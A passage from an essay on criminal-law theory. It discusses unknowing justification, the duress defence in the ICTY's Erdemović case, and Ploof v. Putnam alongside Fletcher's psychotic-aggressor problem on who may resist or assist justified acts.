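| An undefeated reason on which the agent acts (Gardner) | Guilty of the full offence | Guilty of the full offence | Excused |
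| A reasonable belief (usual American rule) | Guilty of the full offence | Guilty of the full offence | Justified |

If the American rule justified the woman's attack, then on the standard view the man with the sword had no right to defend himself, even though he had threatened nobody. Greenawalt's meter reader was in the same position, and Hurd avoided this awkward result by treating that shooting as excused.

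Finkelstein goes further and argues that self-defence is never a justification. She agrees that a justification requires a real need for force, but she also thinks the law is right to judge self-defence by the defender's state of mind. She calls self-defence a "rational excuse", one that rests on the agent's reason for acting and not on any incapacity. She does so partly to extend the defence to defendants such as Judy Norman, who shot her husband in his sleep after he had beaten her and threatened to kill her. A North Carolina court denied Norman the plea of self-defence because no attack was imminent.

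Finkelstein's proposal would put a woman who kills a real attacker in the same category as one who kills a harmless man she mistakes for an attacker. Both deserve an acquittal, but the first can claim more than that she was blameless. Fletcher's division between actual and putative self-defence preserves this difference, but requires two defences where the law now has one.

### Theft or attempted theft

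In *Unwitting Justification*, Westen (2018) doubts that anyone can name a real case of unknowing justification apart from *Dadson*. He still thinks the problem is revealing, because it tests whether wrongdoing depends on the agent's state of mind or only on what the agent brings about.

His main example comes from the philosopher Uwe Steinhoff. Jill sees Earl in a restaurant and shoots him dead because she dislikes his nose. Unknown to her, Earl was about to murder a business rival, and killing him was the only way to prevent it. Under the Model Penal Code, a person is guilty of an attempt if she acts with the culpability the crime requires and does what she believes will bring about the prohibited result. Jill thought she was killing a man without justification, so she is guilty of attempted murder under all of the theories, which differ only on whether she is also guilty of murder.

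The bomb thief is in the same position, which narrows the dispute considerably. Under Robinson's theory, though, the thief would go free unless the law of attempts covered crimes that could not have succeeded.

Westen argues that the choice between murder and attempted murder should depend on why the law punishes completed crimes more heavily. His answer, borrowed from Plato's *Laws*, is that a would-be killer who misses deserves as much punishment as one who hits, but a community that is rightly relieved to have escaped a killing may express that relief in a lighter sentence. The same community would be relieved that Jill fired, because her shot saved an innocent man. Westen would apply the same reasoning to an arsonist who burned a neighbour's cornfield out of malice and so created the firebreak that saved the town.

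Westen also imagines a case with a different result. A bomber crew of five is on a mission that will save a hundred civilians but kill five villagers as a side effect. The villagers don't know they are in danger, but they shoot the crew down in revenge for some animals that an earlier bomb killed. This saves the five villagers, but the five crew members and the hundred civilians die. Westen is inclined to think that villagers who knew the facts could have fired in self-defence. Yet the community would regret the outcome, so he allows that the revenge-seekers might properly face the full penalty for homicide. His test therefore measures how welcome the result was, which is not quite the same as whether the act was permissible.

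Steinhoff objects that it is incoherent to call the same shot a justified killing and an unjustified attempt to kill. If Jill's act was justified, he says, she should go free. Robinson's own explanation of why failed attempts are punishable strengthens the objection. He suggested that they do an intangible harm to the people they target. Steinhoff replies that this harm should then be weighed along with the act's other effects. An insult to Earl's dignity counts for little against his rival's life, so the attempt would be justified as well.

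Westen answers that an attempt is a crime of intent, complete once the person has acted on the intention, so nothing that happens afterwards can justify it. Suppose a shopkeeper fires at a fleeing shoplifter, knowing it is illegal, and misses. The police arrive, notice a fire in a nearby apartment house and save the families inside. Nobody would say that the rescue justified the shot. This is a persuasive defence of convicting Jill, but it somewhat weakens Robinson's original argument. If the law may punish people for what they intend when they have done no harm on balance, a beneficial result does not by itself put an act outside the scope of the criminal law.

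Steinhoff also objects that objective theories make self-defence almost impossible. On such theories, killing Earl was not strictly necessary, because Jill could probably have fired at some angle that knocked his bullet out of the air. Westen replies that this misunderstands necessity. He seems right, because an option that nobody could knowingly have chosen is not a real alternative to killing.

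### What ordinary people think

Both sides had claimed that common intuition supported them, so Robinson and Darley (1998) tested the claim experimentally in *Testing Competing Theories of Justification*. They concluded that lay judgments were consistent with the deeds theory and inconsistent with the reasons theory. They also discussed how codes should define and grade offences, and whether courts should have different forms of acquittal.

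The result counts against the American rule more clearly than against Gardner. Robinson and Darley define the reasons theory as giving a defence to anyone who acts for the right reason, which would include the woman who mistook the swordsman for a killer. Gardner, like Robinson, denies that she was justified. Only cases like those of Dadson and the bomb thief can distinguish Gardner's theory from Robinson's. In the thief's case, the prediction is that people who accept the deeds theory will punish him less than an ordinary thief, but will still punish him.

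Even if people do this, their reason may be the one Westen found in Plato. They could think the theft was wrong and still impose a lighter sentence because they are glad it happened. Public opinion affects whether people see a verdict as fair, but it cannot by itself settle which theory of justification is correct.

### Edwards: an excuse and a good reason

Edwards argues that a person is justified only if there is an undefeated reason for the act and they would have had an excuse if that reason had been absent.

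His example is a doctor who performs laser eye surgery to improve a patient's sight. She believes the patient has not consented but operates anyway, because she thinks better eyesight is reason enough. In fact the patient has consented. The consent removes the objection to operating, so the doctor acts for an undefeated reason and is justified on both Robinson's theory and Gardner's 1996 account. Edwards disagrees because the doctor would have had no excuse without the consent, since any doctor should treat a patient's refusal as decisive. He also argues that she cannot claim credit for consent she didn't know about.

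Another of his examples, adapted from the criminal lawyer Andrew Simester, shows the weakness in Gardner's account more exactly. An attacker runs at a woman, meaning to push her aside and stab the man behind her. She hasn't noticed the man, and she kills the attacker only to avoid a minor injury. Suppose the reason against killing has a weight of 99, the reason to save the man 100 and the reason to avoid the injury 1. The reasons for killing outweigh the reason against it by 101 to 99, and Gardner holds that every reason on the weightier side is undefeated. The woman therefore acted for an undefeated reason, even though the only reason she knew of for killing had a weight of 1, against a reason of 99 not to.

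Simester's remedy requires that the reason a person acts on be, by itself, at least as weighty as the reasons against acting. Edwards constructs a case that passes this test too. A person acts for a selfish reason of weight 11 and believes there are two reasons against, with weights of 100 and 10. The evidence supports her belief, but by chance the larger reason does not exist. She has acted for a sufficient reason, yet she was ready to override someone else's far more important interest.

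By 2010 Gardner had added his own condition that excludes such people. He wrote that an action is justified only if, "were one's reason for acting perchance defeated rather than undefeated", it would still be excused. Edwards points out that this fits badly with Gardner's account of excuses, on which an excuse requires a justified belief. If a justified act requires an excuse, then a justified belief presumably does too, and that excuse requires something else that is justified, and so on without end. Edwards stops the regress by holding that a blameless belief is enough for an excuse, even if it is not justified. This makes excuse more basic than justification, reversing the order Gardner had defended.

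### Who should be convicted

The argument for this view starts from the purpose of a criminal court, which Edwards takes to be convicting people who were at fault in committing an offence and acquitting those who were not. Fault depends on how a person reasoned, given what she believed and what evidence she should have considered, so luck cannot change it. A court should therefore acquit a defendant who reasoned acceptably and convict one who did not, whether or not there turned out to be a good reason for the act. The verdict does not depend on whether the defence counts as a justification or an excuse.

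Dadson and the thief are guilty on this account, because neither would have had an excuse if Waters had been a first offender or the bag had held only clothes. The woman who killed the swordsman is excused. If he had been a real attacker, she would have been justified, and the court would have acquitted her on the same findings about her reasoning.

Simester offers an apparent counterexample from an English case, *Re A (Children)*, in which the court permitted surgeons to separate conjoined twins. The operation would save Jodie but kill Mary, who was going to die anyway. Simester says that the operation was justified and that the surgeons would otherwise have had no possible excuse. Edwards changes one fact by supposing that Jodie has an undetectable allergy to an antibiotic, so that the operation kills both girls. The surgeons have then achieved nothing that could justify Mary's death, but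 surely nobody would blame them. The actual surgeons therefore meet both of his conditions.

A more serious objection is that a person who did nothing wrong should not be convicted, however badly she reasoned. Robinson would say this about convicting her of the full offence, and Edwards does not claim to have refuted every version of the objection. He concludes only that people who reject Robinson's theory because it would give a defence to defendants at fault should accept Edwards's.

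That condition limits the claim about verdicts. Robinson and Edwards would both convict the bomb thief, but Robinson would convict him of attempted theft and Edwards of theft. In a country that punishes attempts less severely, the existence of the bomb could shorten his sentence on Robinson's view. So the distinction between justification and excuse makes no difference to the verdict only if one already assumes that unknown facts cannot reduce a completed crime to an attempt.

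Cases in which people are right for bad reasons are a harder test. Suppose a man smashes a locked case because a fortune-teller told him there was a bomb inside. There is one, and he saves lives, as he meant to. Edwards would have to deny him a justification, because his belief would have been inexcusably foolish had there been no bomb. Edwards accepts a similar result for a doctor who ignores the medical consensus and operates on a patient who, because of an undetectable abnormality, could not have been cured any other way. Convicting the doctor seems fair, since patients depend on doctors to follow the evidence. Convicting the man who broke the case seems much harsher, and here Gardner's original account, under which he is justified, is more attractive.

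Even if the thief is committing a crime, Edwards argues that a bystander who knows about the bomb may not force him to put the bag back. The law generally permits reasonable force to prevent a crime, but Edwards holds that force is reasonable only if there is an undefeated reason to use it, and here the lives at stake count decisively against stopping the thief. A security guard who knew about the bomb would therefore have to let him go, while one who saw only a theft would have an excuse for stopping him.

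## Erdemović: when pressure excuses, and how far

Unlike Dadson, who didn't know the fact that might have justified his shot, Dražen Erdemović knew what he was doing and thought it was wrong. He was a soldier in the Bosnian Serb army, and he pleaded duress, saying he would have died if he had refused.

On 16 July 1995, a few days after his army captured the town of Srebrenica, Erdemović and seven other men from his unit went to a farm near Pilica. There they learned that they had to shoot Muslim men and boys who had surrendered and would be arriving by bus. Erdemović, a 23-year-old private, protested. According to his testimony, which the ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Dražen Erdemović, Judgement* (1997) summarises, his commander, Brano Gojković, told him to hand over his rifle and stand in line with the prisoners. The shooting lasted from ten in the morning until about three in the afternoon and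 killed about 1,200 people. Erdemović thought he had killed about seventy of them. He tried to spare one man who said he had once saved Serbs, but Gojković wanted no witnesses.

A lieutenant colonel then ordered the men to kill about 500 more prisoners in a public building in Pilica. Erdemović refused, three comrades supported him, and he took no part. By his account, the prisoners died anyway.

The ICTY, the United Nations tribunal for crimes committed in the former Yugoslavia, first sentenced Erdemović in 1996, giving him ten years after he pleaded guilty to a crime against humanity. The judges did not accept that he had acted under duress, because they had only his word for it. In October 1997 the Appeals Chamber sent the case back because he had not properly understood the charges when he pleaded. A majority also held that duress is not a complete defence for a soldier who kills innocent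 people, though it can reduce his sentence. The ICTY's oral summary records that two of the five judges, Antonio Cassese and Ninian Stephen, dissented. A new trial chamber then sentenced Erdemović to five years.

### Why the majority refused the defence

Judges Gabrielle Kirk McDonald and Lal Chand Vohrah gave the fullest reasons for the majority, in a joint opinion published by the ICTY (1997). They surveyed national laws and found no agreement on whether duress excuses killing. Civil-law countries such as France and Germany generally allow duress as a defence to any crime, while most common-law countries exclude murder. But they found a general principle that a person who commits a crime under threat of death is less blameworthy.

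They then chose a rule for policy reasons. Commanders in war often threaten soldiers who hesitate to commit atrocities, so the defence would be available most often where civilians most need protection. Li (1997), in *Separate and Dissenting Opinion of Judge Li*, agreed with them about duress and dissented only on sending the case back. He thought a complete defence would both encourage subordinates to kill and help their superiors carry out the killings.

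Thomas Hobbes had already raised a difficulty for this argument. *Rationale of the Defense (as an Excuse)* (2022), a section of an American textbook, quotes his reasoning that a man who will die now if he refuses and later if he obeys gains time by obeying. The ICTY could threaten only prison, not death. Its rule might discourage people from joining a murderous unit, but it would hardly deter a soldier whose commander is about to shoot him. Excusing the soldier would not protect the commander, who would still be guilty of ordering the massacre.

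McDonald and Vohrah also relied on "an absolute moral postulate" against killing the innocent. Like Lord Coleridge's arguments in *Dudley and Stephens*, this is a strong reason to say that Erdemović did wrong but not a reason to deny him an excuse. The two judges could at least answer that, unlike Lord Coleridge, they did not have to impose a fixed penalty. They wrote that the law does not expect heroism, because a court can take human frailty into account in the sentence and in some cases impose no punishment at all.

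Cassese (1997), in *Separate and Dissenting Opinion of Judge Cassese*, replied that a conviction tells the defendant he should have acted differently, however light the sentence. He imagined a van driver who unwittingly brings prisoners to an execution site. The killers order the driver to shoot a prisoner or be killed, so that he will share their guilt and keep quiet. In another example, captors threaten to gouge out a starved concentration-camp inmate's eyes unless he kills a fellow prisoner who is already close to death. Cassese thought it unjust to call either man a criminal.

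Both examples are persuasive, but neither man is a soldier, and the majority limited its ruling to soldiers. The ruling therefore leaves open whether they could be excused, although an absolute rule against killing the innocent would apply to them too.

### If the prisoners would have died anyway

Cassese argued that international law already had a general rule on duress, with no exception for killing. The rule applies only if the person faces an immediate threat of severe and irreparable harm to life or limb, has no adequate way to escape it, does no disproportionate harm, and did not bring the situation on himself. Cassese doubted that killing one person to save another could be proportionate. But he thought a firing squad member's participation might be, if the victims would certainly die whatever he did. If Erdemović had refused and been killed, and the others had gone on shooting, 1,201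 people would have died instead of 1,200.

An Italian court had acquitted a man named Masetti on this ground after the Second World War. He had organised the execution of two partisans on his commander's orders, and the court reasoned that his own death would not have saved them.

Li called the argument absurd because it would clear every member of the squad. If each of the eight men could say that the other seven would have done the killing, nobody would be responsible for it. That is a good objection to treating replaceability as a defence by itself. Companies that say their rivals would do the same thing anyway also have to answer it, whether or not they can plead duress. But the objection is less effective against Cassese, who also required an immediate threat. A man who shot willingly would fail that condition, even if the others could easily have replaced him.

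McDonald and Vohrah objected that Masetti's defence would excuse a soldier whose victims were going to die anyway, but not a father who shoots a stranger because it is the only way to save his child. An ordinary person might find it just as hard to refuse in either case. If the defence exists because the law should not demand too much courage, it is odd for it to depend on whether the victim would have died anyway.

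One answer is that futility affects how much courage it is fair to demand. People may have to accept great danger when refusing could save someone, but it is harder to insist that a man die when his death would help nobody. On this view, the fact that the prisoners would have died anyway helps to excuse Erdemović without making the shooting right. This is better than comparing 1,201 deaths with 1,200, which would be a lesser-evils justification. If that comparison had justified the shooting, then on the standard view the prisoners would have had no right to fight him off.

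The second massacre supports Erdemović on this point, because his refusal did not save those prisoners. It also suggests he may have had a choice that morning, since a few hours later, with three men beside him, he refused an order and survived. The new trial chamber, in the ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Dražen Erdemović, Sentencing Judgement* (1998), noted that he could act bravely once he had weighed the risks. It still found a real risk that he would have died at the farm if he had refused, because there "he had to kill or be killed".

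### What an excuse has to show

The judges disagreed about more than policy, because theorists disagree about why pressure excuses anyone. In *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), Hart argued that it is unfair to punish people unless they had the normal capacity to obey the law and a fair opportunity to use it. Erdemović had the capacity, since he could have put down his rifle, but he lacked a fair opportunity because doing so would probably have got him killed.

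Fletcher's *Excuse* applies a similar idea in two steps. A court asks whether it would be fair to expect the person to resist the pressure, and then whether he was to blame for being under it. Fletcher admits that the first question involves some weighing of harms. The law would probably excuse someone who lies in court to avoid a serious injury, but not someone who maims several people to avoid a minor one. So anyone who excuses Erdemović because he feared death also has to explain why seventy killings were not too many. The best reason available is that refusing would have saved nobody.

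On Hart's theory, a soldier forced at gunpoint to commit a crime has much the same excuse as a civilian, because the threat deprives both of the opportunity to avoid the crime. Being a soldier matters mainly to Fletcher's second step. Someone who joins a unit knowing that it murders prisoners had an earlier and much safer chance to avoid the crime. Erdemović said he had joined the army to feed his family and had chosen a sabotage unit because its work involved "artillery, old iron". Cassese wanted a trial to establish whether the unit was set up to commit crimes and whether Erdemović knew.

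A second theory, which goes back to David Hume, holds that a wrongful act is blameworthy only if it reveals something bad in the agent's character. An excuse shows that the act does not reveal bad character. Erdemović's history fits such an excuse well. He had helped Serb civilians escape from Tuzla and had stopped his fellow soldiers from killing a former colleague, and he confessed to the massacre before any investigator knew of his part in it. The theory sets no special standard for soldiers, although a soldier's conduct on other days may provide more evidence of how he treats prisoners.

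Good people sometimes do terrible things without being under any pressure, which is a difficulty for the theory. A kind man who kills once out of greed has acted out of character, but he has no excuse. Defenders of the theory can reply that the killing reveals greed that nobody had seen before. That seems right, but it makes the act itself the main evidence of his character. Erdemović's acts at the farm show that he valued his own life and his family's safety above the lives of seventy strangers. Most people probably have the same priorities, and defenders of the theory have to explain whether being common makes those priorities innocent.

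Gardner rejected both theories in "The Gist of Excuses" (1998). He argued that people with an excuse have lived up to what others were entitled to expect of them. Under duress, this means showing as much courage as the situation required, and being a coward does not entitle someone to a lower standard. The standard does vary with a person's role, so a firefighter who runs from a fire may be at fault when a passer-by would not be.

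This gives the clearest reason for treating soldiers differently. McDonald and Vohrah came close to it when they wrote that soldiers should resist threats more firmly than civilians because violent death is a known hazard of their work. But soldiers ordinarily accept the risk of being killed by the enemy, and it is less obvious that they accept the risk of being killed by their own commander. A better argument is that armies give soldiers weapons and power over prisoners, and that power brings a duty to protect the prisoners. On that view, Erdemović might fail Gardner's test even though the van driver would pass it.

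The two judges applied their remark about fortitude only to threats against the soldier himself. Erdemović said he feared more for his wife and baby son than for himself. A soldier's role gives him no reason to accept his child's death, so a proven threat to the child should weigh as heavily for him as for a civilian. The second trial chamber made a finding only about the risk to Erdemović's own life.

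Gardner's theory does not support the majority's rule, though. If a soldier has shown all the courage his role demands, he has a full excuse and a court should acquit him, but the majority would convict him.

More recent work puts less weight on courage. In "The Power of Excuses" (2019), Paulina Sliwa argues that an excuse shows that the agent's intention was morally adequate even though the act was wrong. A man who misses a promised meeting because his train broke down fully intended to be there. Duress is harder to fit into this account, because Erdemović meant to fire at each group of prisoners. Even if he kept a deeper commitment not to kill, and acted on it again as soon as he could, at the public building, he set it aside at the farm to save his own life. One still has to decide whether his intention there was morally adequate.

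On Edwards's 2025 account, fault depends on how a person reasoned, which leaves a similar question open. Erdemović made no mistake about the facts, so whether he reasoned acceptably depends on how much weight a person may give to his own life. Gardner's role-based standard is one way to settle that.

| Theory | What excuses | The soldier at the farm | The van driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair opportunity (Hart) | The agent had no fair chance to obey the law | Excused, unless he knowingly joined a murderous unit | Excused |
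| Character | The act reveals no bad character | Probably excused | Probably excused |
| Role (Gardner) | The agent met the standard of courage for the role | Doubtful | Probably excused |
| Intention (Sliwa) | The agent's intention was adequate | Unclear | Unclear |

### Whether duress is a justification

All of these theories assume that the person under duress did wrong. Peter Westen and James Mangiafico denied this in 2003, arguing that duress is a justification. Chin cites their article as one side of a continuing dispute.

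The wording of the defence gives their position some support. Under the Model Penal Code, duress is available if "a person of reasonable firmness" in the same situation would have been unable to resist. It seems strange for the law to insist that a defendant ought to have held out when a reasonably firm person would have given in. Ordinary morality also allows people to give some extra weight to their own lives and to the people they love, so a person might be permitted to give in to a threat even when, counted impartially, giving in would do slightly more harm than resisting.

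This is convincing for small wrongs, such as breaking a car window at gunpoint. Agule holds in *Distinctive Duress* that duress is sometimes an ordinary justification and sometimes an ordinary excuse.

Huigens (2004), in *Duress Is Not a Justification*, disagreed with Westen and Mangiafico. The usual reply to their view is that reasonable firmness is a standard for people, not acts. It sets how much pressure a person must withstand to avoid blame if he eventually gives in, and he can meet it while doing something that nobody had a right to do. *A Societal Reliance Theory of Criminal Duress* uses the example of armed robbery under threat and notes that the robber plainly knows he is doing wrong. Theorists call his duress an excuse partly because society does not want others to copy him.

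Even if Erdemović could give extra weight to his own life, that would hardly have entitled him to shoot seventy people who threatened nobody. If he had been justified, a willing stranger would also have been permitted to do the shooting for him. The better conclusion is Agule's, that whether duress is a justification or an excuse depends on the case. For Erdemović only an excuse is plausible, and the remaining question is whether it was a full one.

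### Degrees of blame

Suppose three soldiers are ordered to shoot a prisoner. The first will lose a week's leave if he refuses, the second will go to prison for ten years, and the third will die. If all three obey, the first has almost no excuse. The second is still to blame, but less than the first, and the third is less to blame than the second. There is no obvious point at which blame disappears, though a court has to choose one.

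How hard it is to do the right thing varies from one soldier to the next. In "Difficulty and Degrees of Moral Praiseworthiness and Blameworthiness" (2016), the philosopher Dana Nelkin distinguishes two kinds of difficulty. An act can be difficult because it takes great effort, as it does for someone who is exhausted or panicking, or because it requires a great sacrifice. Erdemović could have put down his rifle with almost no effort, but he would have had to give up nearly everything.

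Each of the main theories can explain why difficulty reduces blame. On Hart's theory, people have a less fair opportunity to obey the law as the consequences of obeying get worse. On the character theory, giving in to a terrible threat is weaker evidence of indifference to the victim than giving in to a mild one. On Gardner's theory, a soldier who holds out for a while before giving in falls less far below the standard than one who obeys at once. But none of these theories has to treat every difficulty as reducing blame. If a soldier finds it hard to spare prisoners because he hates them, that difficulty doesn't make him less to blame for killing them.

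Erdemović went on killing for most of the day, which the ICTY judges treated as an aggravating factor. If Gojković's threat lasted all day, refusing was as hard at the last bus as at the first, and the threat excuses every killing to the same degree. But a partial excuse leaves him some blame for each killing, and that blame adds up across seventy killings.

Chin notes that American courts consider failed justifications as well as failed excuses in sentencing. Federal sentencing guidelines, which McDonald and Vohrah quote, allow a shorter sentence for duress that falls short of a complete defence. The size of the reduction normally depends on how reasonable the defendant's response was and on how much harm it would have done if the facts had been as he believed. This has an advantage over a simple choice between guilty and not guilty, because the conviction records that the defendant did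 wrong and deserves some blame, and the sentence can reflect how much.

The drop in Erdemović's sentence from ten years to five doesn't measure how far duress excused him, because sentences also reflect other factors. The first trial chamber had already given him credit for his youth, remorse, guilty plea and cooperation. At the second hearing, the judges accepted that he had acted under duress, but the charge had also changed from a crime against humanity to a war crime. The prosecution and defence had jointly recommended seven years, and the judges did not say how much any single factor reduced the sentence. Li thought the two charges were equally serious when the acts were the same. If he was right, duress probably explains more of the reduction.

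Even the first sentence, ten years, was short for killing about seventy people. It comes to about 52 days for each victim, and the later five-year sentence to about 26. The judges imposed the ten years without accepting that anyone had forced him, so much of the leniency must have had other causes. Some of these, such as helping prosecutors find other killers, are good reasons for a shorter sentence but do not make the shooting any less culpable. For the sentence to express a partial excuse, the court would need to state separately how much it took off for duress.

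Cassese's objection to token sentences is decisive if the excuse is complete, because a person who deserves no blame should not be convicted. It is much weaker if the excuse is partial, because a conviction with a reduced sentence then accurately reflects the person's reduced blame. Erdemović's excuse was strong, but he was a soldier with power over prisoners, and nobody had established what he knew about his unit when he joined it. Cassese wanted a trial on those questions, but the majority's ruling made them irrelevant to guilt. According to the International Crimes Database's *The Prosecutor v. Dražen Erdemović*, neither side appealed against the second sentence, and Erdemović went to Norway in August 1998 to serve it.

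## Ploof v. Putnam and the blameless attacker: who may resist and who may help

On 13 November 1904, Sylvester Ploof was sailing a loaded sloop on Lake Champlain with his wife and two children when a violent storm struck. He tied up at a private dock on Henry Putnam's island. Putnam's caretaker untied the rope, and the storm drove the sloop ashore, destroyed it and its contents, and threw the family into the lake and onto the shore, injuring them.

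Ploof sued Putnam, who replied that the law gave Ploof no claim even if all of this was true. The Supreme Court of Vermont disagreed. Munson (1908) explained for the court in *Sylvester A. Ploof v. Henry W. Putnam* that necessity can justify entering another person's land, especially to save human life. In Mouse's Case, one of his precedents, a ferry with forty-seven passengers was caught in a storm. One passenger threw another's casket overboard to keep the ferry from sinking, and the judges held that he had acted lawfully.

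This ruling established only that Ploof would have a good claim if he could prove his facts. He proved them at a trial in 1909 and was awarded $650, according to Vogel (2001), in *Cases in Context*. Putnam appealed again, arguing that the caretaker had acted on his own account, and lost. Powers (1910), writing for the court in *Ploof v. Putnam*, said that casting off a stranger's rope would ordinarily be "proper and lawful" but was unlawful in the storm. The family's danger gave them a justification for using the dock, which took away the owner's usual right to remove them.

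The caretaker may have had another motive. Vogel found that the Ploofs were a poor family who lived on their boat, and that lakeshore residents called them pirates and accused them of stealing from holiday homes. Even if true, the accusations would not have affected the family's right to use the dock that day. Whether Ploof would have owed Putnam for damage to the dock is a separate question, which *Vincent v. Lake Erie* raised in 1910.

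### The attacker in the elevator

Fletcher's best-known hypothetical case, introduced in *Proportionality and the Psychotic Aggressor* (1973), is the opposite of Ploof's. A psychotic man attacks a woman in an elevator, and she has to defend herself. He isn't to blame for the attack, but almost everyone thinks she may kill him if that is necessary to stop him.

Fletcher (1993) returned to the case two decades later in *The Psychotic Aggressor* and asked whether the woman's self-defence is right or merely a human reaction that nobody should blame. If she had only an excuse, a stranger could not lawfully help her, and the attacker would be entitled to defend himself against her. Both results are hard to accept, which is a good reason to say she is justified.

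It is less obvious why she is justified. Killing one person to save another does not avert a greater harm, and if two psychotic men attacked her together, killing both would kill more people than it saved. In *Justification*, Fletcher considers giving less weight to an attacker's interests because he is a culpable wrongdoer. That reason applies to a robber, but not to the man in the elevator, who is not culpable.

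Fletcher's own answer relies on the defender's autonomy. *Self-Defense and the Psychotic Aggressor* develops this approach, basing the right to use force on the wrongful invasion of the victim's autonomy, not on the attacker's guilt. This also explains why a stranger may help, since the invasion is just as wrongful whoever repels it.

### What the traditional rule permits

The traditional rule, already applied to the lifeboat, is that anyone may help with a justified act and nobody may forcibly resist it. People may resist a wrongful act but may not help with it, even if the wrongdoer has an excuse. Resisting a wrongful act is itself justified, so others may help the person resisting, and the wrongdoer may not fight back.

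| | Ploof's mooring | The attack in the elevator |
|---|---|---|
| May the person affected resist? | No | Yes |
| May a stranger help that person resist? | No | Yes |
| May a stranger help the mooring or the attack? | Yes | No |
| May Ploof or the attacker use force against resistance? | Yes | No |

A stranger on the dock could therefore have held the rope for Ploof and, if necessary, held off the caretaker.

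Some older statutes fit this scheme badly. In a footnote to the 1973 article, Fletcher points out that California's code let someone kill to defend only certain people, such as a spouse, parent, child or servant. He sees this limit as a trace of the theory of excuses, because the reason for it is that people can hardly help protecting those close to them. If defensive force is justified, it should not matter whether the helper knows the victim.

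In *Justifications and the Criminal Liability of Accessories*, Husak (1989) doubts that classifying a defence as a justification or an excuse can settle who may help. In one of his examples, someone threatens to bloody a child's nose unless the child's father burgles a house. A sympathetic friend, whom nobody has threatened, lends the father a ladder. Duress is usually an excuse, so under the traditional rule the friend has no defence.

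The friend can still argue that the burglary itself was justified, so this result is less harsh than it may look. If the threat had been to kill the child, the burglary would have been the lesser evil, and both men could have relied on that justification. Here the threat was only a bloody nose. The father's distress may still excuse him, but the friend was free to weigh the harms calmly. The rule gives a defensible answer in this case, but only after someone has decided whether the burglary was permissible.

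### Fletcher's argument against opposed justifications

In a passage Hurd quotes, Fletcher wrote that it is "logically impossible for both sides in a conflict to be justified". Schopp (1993), in *Justification Defenses And Just Convictions*, sets out the reasoning, which Ploof's case can illustrate. A justified act is the right act, because it protects a superior interest or right. If Ploof is right to tie up, he has a right to do it, and everyone else has a duty not to interfere. The caretaker breaches that duty by untying the rope, so he cannot be justified.

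Fletcher also had a practical reason for treating mistaken self-defence as an excuse. He thought the law should guide people away from violence, which it cannot do if it authorises both sides of a fight. Suppose two people each reasonably but mistakenly believe that the other is attacking. If a reasonable belief were enough for a justification, both could lawfully fight, and police who separated them would be interfering with two justified acts.

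He can deal with *People v. Young*, a New York case from 1962, in the same way. Young saw two men struggling with a youth and stepped in to help the youth, not knowing that the men were plain-clothes police officers making a lawful arrest. Greenawalt thinks that Young and the officers were all justified. On Fletcher's view Young had at most an excuse, so the officers could resist him.

Robinson reaches the same conclusion through his theory that the facts alone justify an act. If an act prevents more harm than it causes, stopping it does more harm than good. Leaving the sloop tied up saves a family and does almost no harm, so untying it makes things worse, whatever the caretaker believes.

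Robinson's version also avoids a difficulty that Schopp describes in Fletcher's. Suppose the bomb thief does not know there is a bomb in the bag, but a passer-by does and holds the door for the thief. Fletcher has to say that the passer-by is justified and the thief is not, so the passer-by has justifiably helped with an unjustified theft. For Robinson both are justified, although the thief is still guilty of an attempt.

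Arrests are a problem for both men's views. Greenawalt imagines that strong evidence implicates a woman called Megan in a murder she did not commit. He thinks the officer may use force to arrest her and she may not resist, although she has a right not to be arrested. If the officer's mistake gave him only an excuse, she could fight him. The best reply is probably that the justification for an arrest depends on a warrant and good evidence, not on guilt. Otherwise, every suspect who knew she was innocent could lawfully fight the police. But that reply makes some justifications depend on evidence.

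Fletcher's argument is weakest where it moves from doing the right thing to having a right against interference. Schopp argues that a justification is an exception to a prohibition, so it only permits an act. He imagines a police officer who finds a six-year-old with a loaded gun. The boy has already killed his sister, apparently thinking it was a game, and now points the gun at the officer and begins to pull the trigger. The officer may shoot, but people would praise him if he held his fire despite the risk. A justified act therefore need not be the best act available or a duty.

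A bare permission to act doesn't oblige other people to allow the act. If two people see a banknote in the street, each may try to pick it up first. Dressler makes the same point with a case, reported by Schopp, in which two swimmers from a sinking ship reach for a plank that can carry only one of them. It is at least arguable that each may keep the other off. Neither has misread the situation, so Fletcher cannot appeal to a mistake.

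Ploof had more than a bare permission, because Putnam had a duty to leave the rope alone. That duty was easy to defend because the family's lives were at stake and complying would have burdened Putnam very little. It does not follow that people must submit to a justified act that will kill them.

### The justified bomber

Westen's bomber case is a harder test of the traditional rule if the villagers know about the raid in advance. Suppose that the villagers have an anti-aircraft gun, and that a single pilot is about to bomb a munitions factory in a just war, which will again save a hundred civilians and kill five villagers. The raid is justified because there is no less harmful way to destroy the factory. The villagers have done nothing to lose their right not to be killed, and the pilot will infringe that right without violating it.

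Under the traditional rule, the villagers may not fire. Fletcher, Robinson and Hurd all hold that opposed acts cannot both be justified, which commits them to this answer. The number of deaths is also a reason for it. If the villagers fire, they kill a pilot who is acting permissibly, and a hundred other people die because the raid has failed.

Steinhoff argues that the pilot's justification does not cancel the villagers' rights, so they may defend themselves when the pilot is about to infringe those rights. Greenawalt and Husak leave room for the same answer. Greenawalt denies that justified acts are always immune from resistance. Husak thinks that justified conduct is permissible but not necessarily commendable, and he suggests that a similar analysis applies to people who interfere with it. Dressler considers a more lopsided case, in which killing one innocent person is the only way to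 save a thousand children. He thinks one could plausibly say both that the killing is justified and that the victim may use deadly force to prevent it.

People do not ordinarily have to give up their lives to save strangers. If a villager could save the hundred civilians by throwing herself on a mine, she would be heroic to do it, but she would not wrong them by refusing. Shooting the pilot goes further than refusing to sacrifice herself, because it kills someone. She could not kill an innocent bystander to save herself. Hale said the same of a man whose attacker orders him to kill. The villagers' case depends on the pilot not being a bystander. He is about to kill them, and they want only to stop him. That seems enough to permit five people to shoot one pilot, but it is less clear that one villager could shoot down a crew of ten.

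Unlike the villagers, a gunner in the next valley is out of range of the bombs, so he would not be protecting his own life. He has no special reason to prefer the five villagers to the hundred civilians, so he should not shoot, and he may help the pilot. The case of an outsider whose sister is one of the villagers is harder. If the villagers may fire because people can give extra weight to their own lives, he can probably give some extra weight to his sister's.

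The villagers may therefore resist even though strangers may not help them, a combination the traditional rule does not allow. Their permission is personal, as excuses are, but they need not admit to doing wrong. Fletcher could reply that they have only an excuse, and section 35 of the German code, which does not compare harms, would probably excuse them. On either view a court would acquit the villagers and strangers would have to stay out, so the views differ only on whether the villagers wronged the pilot. A personal permission seems the better description, because it would be strange to expect the survivors to apologise for refusing to be killed.

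### Who is liable to defensive force

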